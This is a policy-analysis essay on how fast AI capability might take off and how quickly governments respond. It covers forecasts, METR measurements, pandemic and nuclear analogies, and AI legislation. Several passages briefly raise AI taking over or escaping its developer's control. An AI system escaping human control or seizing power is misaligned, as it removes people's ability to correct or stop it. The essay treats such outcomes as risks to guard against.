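In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate the one-year takeoff would stretch to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI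 that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The August revision changed little.

The forecasts changed a lot in the November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI better at AI research than a company's whole human staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which implied that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of their models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

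The AI 2027 group deserves credit for publishing its errors, and it may be right about 2027. But its forecast has moved so much in three months, and may move again in the spring, that it is a poor basis for planning legislation.

Christiano, who proposed an economic test for gradual takeoff, also moved in the same direction. He now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

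Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The same evidence counted against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without more chips, since progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while growth in its training compute had not sped up. But a shortage of chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms also show their value only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never discover them. A week later Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that this problem would probably slow progress only slightly.

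The difference between these views may not matter much for governments. In the first version of his November post, Davidson wrote that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and that "we can't handle that."

### How quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory

Forethought's paper extends the argument from AI to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. The paper argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world would probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

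To show what that would mean for institutions, Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But people would not speed up along with technology, so the better comparison is a century at its normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the earlier model's terms, the institutional lag stays the same in calendar time, but far more happens during it.

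Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, expect a long response window. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. In slides with the same title and argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products companies build with it, and both from the slower stages in which people adopt the products and reorganise their lives and work around them. Tests of a model cover only the first stage and do not show whether a product is useful. If the later stages determine how quickly AI changes society, governments have decades to respond and can mostly rely on the institutions they already have.

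*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that jobs are the wrong thing to ask about, because AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

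Slow adoption by hospitals, schools and small firms does not necessarily lengthen the response window, because it does not slow down an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones. Davidson made this point in 2023, when he expected AI researchers to adopt AI almost as fast as its abilities grew. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy while a laboratory crosses the dangerous range in two years. Slow diffusion would then make matters worse for governments, because they would see little change around them.

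In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the evaluation group METR proposes a question on which the two sides clearly disagree. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics and materials would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028. Forethought's answer is about ten or more, while someone who thinks factories and experiments limit the pace of progress would give a much lower number.

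### Measurements from 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

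The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

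A straight line on METR's time-horizon chart does not show that AI became more capable by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

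The tasks are also weighted towards work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which laboratories had targeted and where correct answers are easy to reward. METR's update included work that needs more judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

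Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of the tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that convert a time horizon directly into a date for automated research. It is a weaker objection to forecasts that AI will speed up research, because a company can save a lot of time with an AI that does thousands of short tasks.

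METR measured the speed-up more directly at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark result behind this as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That result fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

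Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it would be helping researchers far more than twofold. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which had not sped up, so better algorithms must account for the whole gain. If algorithms had supplied half of past progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. After allowing for a range of assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated a roughly tenfold boost to labour, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The match is suggestive, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

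Anthropic considers its own threshold for dramatic acceleration met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information, and it adds no new measurement to METR's.

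Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and better organisation. Yet in an interview covered by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a report with figures, though the situation could also have changed in the weeks between them. Google's result still shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to double the pace of progress, so other developers may not match Anthropic's rate soon.

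### Progress hidden inside laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of that evidence. Cotra, Davidson and the AI 2027 group all revised their views in response to this one assessment, so their agreement in November should not count as independent findings.

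Even the public benchmark record is incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had built but not released are included. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, so a regulator who follows products on the market would have missed the acceleration.

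Delays in disclosure also shorten the response window, even when takeoff itself is no shorter. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the company had already passed that mark. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after mid-July.

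People outside the AI field also tend to underestimate its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

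The length of the window also depends on when it opened, meaning when outsiders could first see the danger. If it opened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, and outside action stops helping at the end of 2027, the window is almost five years long and more than three and a half of those years have passed. If it opened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, the same end date makes it about 20 months long, which in the earlier example would be too short even for a government that had prepared.

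## What the pandemic and restrained technologies suggest

A long time to respond helps only if institutions use it. Takeoff has not yet fully tested them, so both sides have looked at how institutions handled other dangers. Pessimists mostly cite COVID-19, while optimists cite technologies that people slowed or gave up because they seemed unsafe or wrong.

### Three tests from the pandemic

People expect a gradual takeoff to let institutions learn from experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

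Her example of failing to learn from experience was SARS, an earlier coronavirus that never spread as widely. Governments learned some lessons from it, but those lessons did not apply well to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. General AI might similarly differ from weaker AI in ways that make earlier lessons less useful.

Western countries had at least a month of warning while COVID-19 was spreading in China. They could have stocked up on protective equipment and expanded testing, but most did not. Experts had also warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely. Krakovna thought this failure to prepare for a widely recognised danger, even when the precautions were cheap, boded badly for AI, whose dangers are harder to picture.

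Consensus that the virus was a serious threat also came late. In March 2020 many people still dismissed it as overblown or no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked appearing to panic. Krakovna expected people to dismiss each advance in AI as not being real AI, so Yudkowsky's fire-alarm problem would remain even in a gradual takeoff. She concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions exist when general AI arrives.

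Later inquiries support her account of the warning signs. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that too many countries chose to "wait and see" for a month after the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel calling February 2020 "a lost month". Hallett, who chairs Britain's official inquiry, used the same phrase about Britain in *Module 2 Report*. Evidence to her inquiry suggests that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

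But the Independent Panel also found that the countries that did well had built on lessons from earlier outbreaks or had plans they could adapt, and that a country's wealth did not predict its success. So although the pandemic is poor evidence that governments prepare without being pushed, it is fairly good evidence that preparation helps.

### Whether a pandemic resembles a gradual takeoff

Matthew Barnett replied in the comments that the pandemic had more in common with a fast takeoff. The virus did not matter to anyone until it appeared, whereas in a gradual takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work. He expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars. By contrast, people needed months of data to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, and it mostly killed old people, whose deaths tend to cause less alarm.

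Another reader replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings. Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's point. She thought the pandemic response from early 2020 onwards was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and that only readiness before 2020 was a test of the gradual takeoff case.

About 17 years passed between SARS and COVID-19, but most governments were still not ready. In the simple model of window and lag, a government with that long to respond always acts in time, even if it starts from nothing. In practice, the lag begins only when officials treat a problem as urgent, and many never did. The model therefore overestimates how well governments would respond to a very slow takeoff, so advance work may still be valuable in that case.

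Krakovna also doubted that obvious effects from AI would make people worry about what comes next. She thought that if every home had a robot, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, while others would point out that their robot was not trying to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to rise steadily, with no consensus until late.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, was more hopeful. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough in a takeoff lasting years. He admitted that without a sudden crisis, there might be nothing to prompt such quick decisions. He also expected the causes of misalignment to be much the same in weak and strong AI, so researchers could find and fix them early, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from emerging. Shah at first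 blamed part of the failure on new problems such as broken supply chains, but softened this claim when another reader pointed out that governments had failed at familiar problems too.

Shah thought institutions worked well enough to keep the chance of extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50. He reasoned that people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and even the lower one allows for a terrible risk.

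He also mentioned a more optimistic inference, without accepting it. Public health measures reduced deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, so perhaps people would also avert the worst effects of AI. But a law passed after an AI system has escaped human control may protect nobody, whereas a late lockdown still protects everyone who has not yet caught the virus.

Countries also differed widely in how they handled the virus, and one reader expected AI companies to differ as much, with some as careful as New Zealand and Singapore. Careful companies would help less than careful countries did, because a company cannot protect its customers from a careless rival's system the way New Zealand could protect its people by closing its borders.

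### Later verdicts on the pandemic

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna added more failures to her list. Britain had put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Several countries banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading there. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. Small AI disasters might give them that practice.

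Hallett is less encouraging about Britain. She found that its governments repeated many of their early mistakes in autumn 2020, although scientists had predicted a second wave and the data had improved. Scotland did better by acting quickly on local outbreaks. The governments planned the end of the 2021 lockdown better, but still had no detailed plan for a variant that could evade immunity. So they did learn, but incompletely and over a year or more. AI now changes so much in a year that a lesson about one generation of systems may be out of date before officials have absorbed it.

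*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* (2022) drew on the whole course of the pandemic and predicted a middling outcome for AI. AGI would not be banned, and would not go away even after millions of deaths. People would get by with partial, improvised solutions while misinformation and party politics prevented agreement. The post called policy useless for alignment unless governments became far more competent, but also said AI safety researchers worried too much. One commenter objected that if nearly all possible outcomes are extinction, the middling outcome is extinction too. The objection is sound. COVID-19 ended as it did partly because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected, which has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

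Nate Soares of MIRI drew the most pessimistic lesson from the pandemic. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, particularly by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argued that winning this ban should have been far easier than restraining AI. The research often depends on public money, and he thought only a handful of scientists really wanted it. Yet he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

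Critics replied that governments had acted firmly on other threats, citing the Y2K computer bug, the attacks of 11 September 2001, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Soviet weapons. One critic added that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law, so 2022 was too early to call the effort a failure. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That was much less than a worldwide ban, and it came five years after the pandemic began, which is longer than many forecasters now expect takeoff to last.

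### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) examined why AI safety researchers had hardly considered doing so, and argued that restraining technology is ordinary. She listed valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns seem to have slowed drastically, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and some medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even without an explicit agreement not to, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Grace inferred that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume.

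Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty scientists at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 stayed up until midnight discussing its hazards after a lecture by the biochemist Paul Berg. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that scientists at a 1973 conference decided to take their worries to the public. In 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium.

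The letter covered only two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. In February 1975, less than a year after the letter, a conference at Asilomar in California refined the ban and partly lifted it. In its place, the scientists adopted the principle that each experiment's containment should match its estimated risk.

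The restraint took about three years to arrange and was brief and narrow. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. Not all scientists welcomed caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer.

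Geoengineering is a longer-lasting example. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from Grace's own research group, AI Impacts, estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit by mid-century at roughly a thousand times as much. Until 2006 scientists had a taboo against publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

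Outdoor geoengineering experiments have been easier to stop. Researchers planned two between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. AI Impacts attributes this to the opposition of most climate scientists, which makes funding hard to get, and to environmental groups that campaigned against particular experiments. Without experiments, nobody has shown that the method is safe, so large countries decline to use it. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present it as an emergency remedy now that warming has exceeded 1.5 degrees for months at a time.

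In both cases, scientists or small campaigns imposed restraint before an industry had grown up around the technology. The argument about gradual takeoff depends on legislatures responding to a visible danger, which none had to do in either case. It is also too late for a taboo among scientists to stop AI research, because many people have already built careers on it.

Nuclear power is a closer match, because voters and regulators did constrain a working industry. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and that Italy banned nuclear power. It suggests that regulators are strict partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. But public alarm was hard to direct. Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactor design,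 yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

A few analogies can shift an estimate, but not by much. Suppose someone thinks governments have a 50 percent chance of handling AI well, and that a failure like the one in February 2020 is twice as likely if they will handle AI badly as if they will handle it well. The failure should then lower the estimate to 33 percent. Three independent failures would lower it to 11 percent, but several Western governments making the same mistake in the same month is closer to one independent failure than to three.

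The choice of cases also affects how feasible restraint looks. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones nobody built. He noted that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though many still need checking. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than engines. A list of successes also leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed.

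AI combines commercial value, military rivalry and speed, while each of the main analogies lacks at least one of them.

| Case | Commercial value | Military rivalry | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Lacking: nobody gained by spreading the virus, though containment hurt business | Lacking | Present: cases multiplied within weeks |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly lacking: products were still years away | Weak | Lacking: a few laboratories did the work |
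| Geoengineering | Large benefits, but hard for one company to capture | Weak | Lacking: warming builds up over decades |
| Human cloning | Small | Weak | Lacking: a cloned child takes a generation to grow up |
| Nuclear power | Present, though part of the benefit is better public health | Weak for electricity itself | Lacking: plants take years to build |

AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt its examples of restrained technologies is that it is unclear who would have profited from them. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly finds that most technologies people gave up voluntarily had visible, continuing harms or offered no great advantage.

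Maas found that countries have more readily abandoned technologies that needed long development and had no profitable uses along the way. A gradual takeoff is nearly the opposite, because its earlier, weaker systems are already useful. Governments learn about AI's risks from the same products that earn companies the money to continue developing it.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison for military rivalry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. After the first atomic bombs, great powers seriously discussed handing the technology to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later, when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained by keeping the weapons from spreading.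 Hatz argues that this history can supply concepts, warnings and bolder proposals even where AI differs from nuclear weapons. Using it to forecast how governments will behave, however, requires a close resemblance between the two.

Fast progress makes restraint harder to maintain as well as harder to start. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, so many more groups could build it. Berg and his colleagues faced no similar problem during the three years they spent arranging their moratorium.

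## How quickly governments have acted on AI

Governments now have a record on AI, so estimates of their institutional lag no longer have to rely on analogies. The length of the lag depends on whether it is measured from a bill's introduction or, as in the earlier model, from when officials notice a problem. Most governments noticed the problem soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

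### From proposal to working law

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages | The Digital Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | None so far |
| US executive order on AI safety | No public proposal stage | 30 October 2023 | Same day | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
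| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Passed the legislature in August 2024 | Never | The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | A federal override could limit it |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Amendments weakened it before it took effect |
| British AI Safety Institute | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | Same month | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
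| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No statute | Early 2024 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The April 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to work out rules for these models when the rest of the law was well advanced. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

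The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, will take much longer to apply. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (29 June 2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

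Lawmakers arranged the delay much faster than they had written the law. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to a Council of the EU record. The law firm Cooley notes that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The process took eight months. The comparison is not quite fair, because changing a date is easier than writing a long law, but it shows that EU institutions can legislate within a year when a deadline forces them to. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause on AI regulation.

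In the United States, the president acted sooner than any legislature. Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI 11 months after ChatGPT's release, using existing emergency powers to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. But presidents can revoke executive orders, as well as issue them, without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

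California took longer to pass a law. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53. This weaker law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

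SB 53 took effect 12 months after it was introduced, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and 37 months after ChatGPT was released. The 37 months are close to the three years that the earlier model assumed for an unprepared government. The 12 months support the claim that preparation shortens the lag, since the main disputes had already been identified through SB 1047, which was vetoed. But this is only one case, and SB 53 also passed faster because it required less.

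New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

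Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within two days of each other in November 2023. Both test advanced models, and both later dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American institute outlasted the executive order that Biden issued the same week. An office with staff, expertise and working relations with AI companies seems harder to abolish than a reporting rule, although a new government can change the office's priorities.

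A government can write binding rules on AI in months rather than years. China published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023 and brought a softened version into force that August. A government agency wrote the rules, so they did not have to pass through a legislature. They mainly covered what such services may tell the public, so they did little about the dangers of a takeoff.

### The fight over state laws

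Congress has passed no general law on AI safety in the four years since ChatGPT's release, so American rules come mainly from the states. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried several times to override those rules.

- May to July 2025: the House of Representatives passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order that sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholds some broadband funds from states whose laws it considers "onerous".
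- 20 March 2026: the White House asks Congress for a light national standard to replace state rules.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a three-year override in a draft bill.
- 1 July 2026: the Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan proposes that state laws stronger than the federal bill should stand.

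None of these attempts has produced a federal statute, but state laws have become weaker. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, later sued over it. The state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new version relies mostly on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, so federal pressure may not have been decisive.

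EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency has the authority to cancel state laws. Congress does, so the final text of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, matters more. The version Broadband Breakfast describes would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan's later proposal would make the federal rules a minimum, and it is more likely to advance in the House because Democrats will control it from January 2027.

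A federal law could shorten the lag nationwide, because it would cover states that have done nothing. A weak federal law that fully overrode state laws would lengthen it, since states could not respond to new dangers while the override lasted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

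### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Officials acted within days when AI found weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. It told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Both governments said there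 was no immediate threat to most users.

The two governments could move this fast because the remedy already existed and deadlines were already set. The American standards agency had opened a public competition for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. New purchases for US national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030, as Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

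The warning did not itself protect any systems, however, and the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said the deadlines "aren't optional", which suggests that some organisations had treated them as optional. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so earlier work had reduced the danger before anyone announced it. The advice took days, but post-quantum protection took about eight years to develop and will take several more to install everywhere.

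Secrecy made the warning harder to interpret. Otto linked it to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The NCSC then said that the warning came from a separate discovery, but would not name the affected algorithms. Anthropic's attack did not break the new standards, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Officials were therefore urging organisations to move quickly to standards that another AI result had just made look slightly weaker. In *Cryptographic agility*, the NCSC says that organisations must keep pace as cryptography develops faster than they are used to. Agility means being able to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system.

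This is good evidence that governments can respond quickly to a dangerous AI result when an agency is clearly responsible, the remedy is ready and nobody powerful opposes it. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to AI that might escape its developer's control, for which there is no comparable remedy. The warnings were also requests for users of encryption to protect themselves, and placed no limits on AI development.

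### Talks between the United States and China

International agreement has been slower and has produced less. Biden and Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

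During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both parts of the agreement and says the next round of talks would take place in November.

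The U.S.-China agreement to set up an AI safety channel left out most of what would make it useful. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

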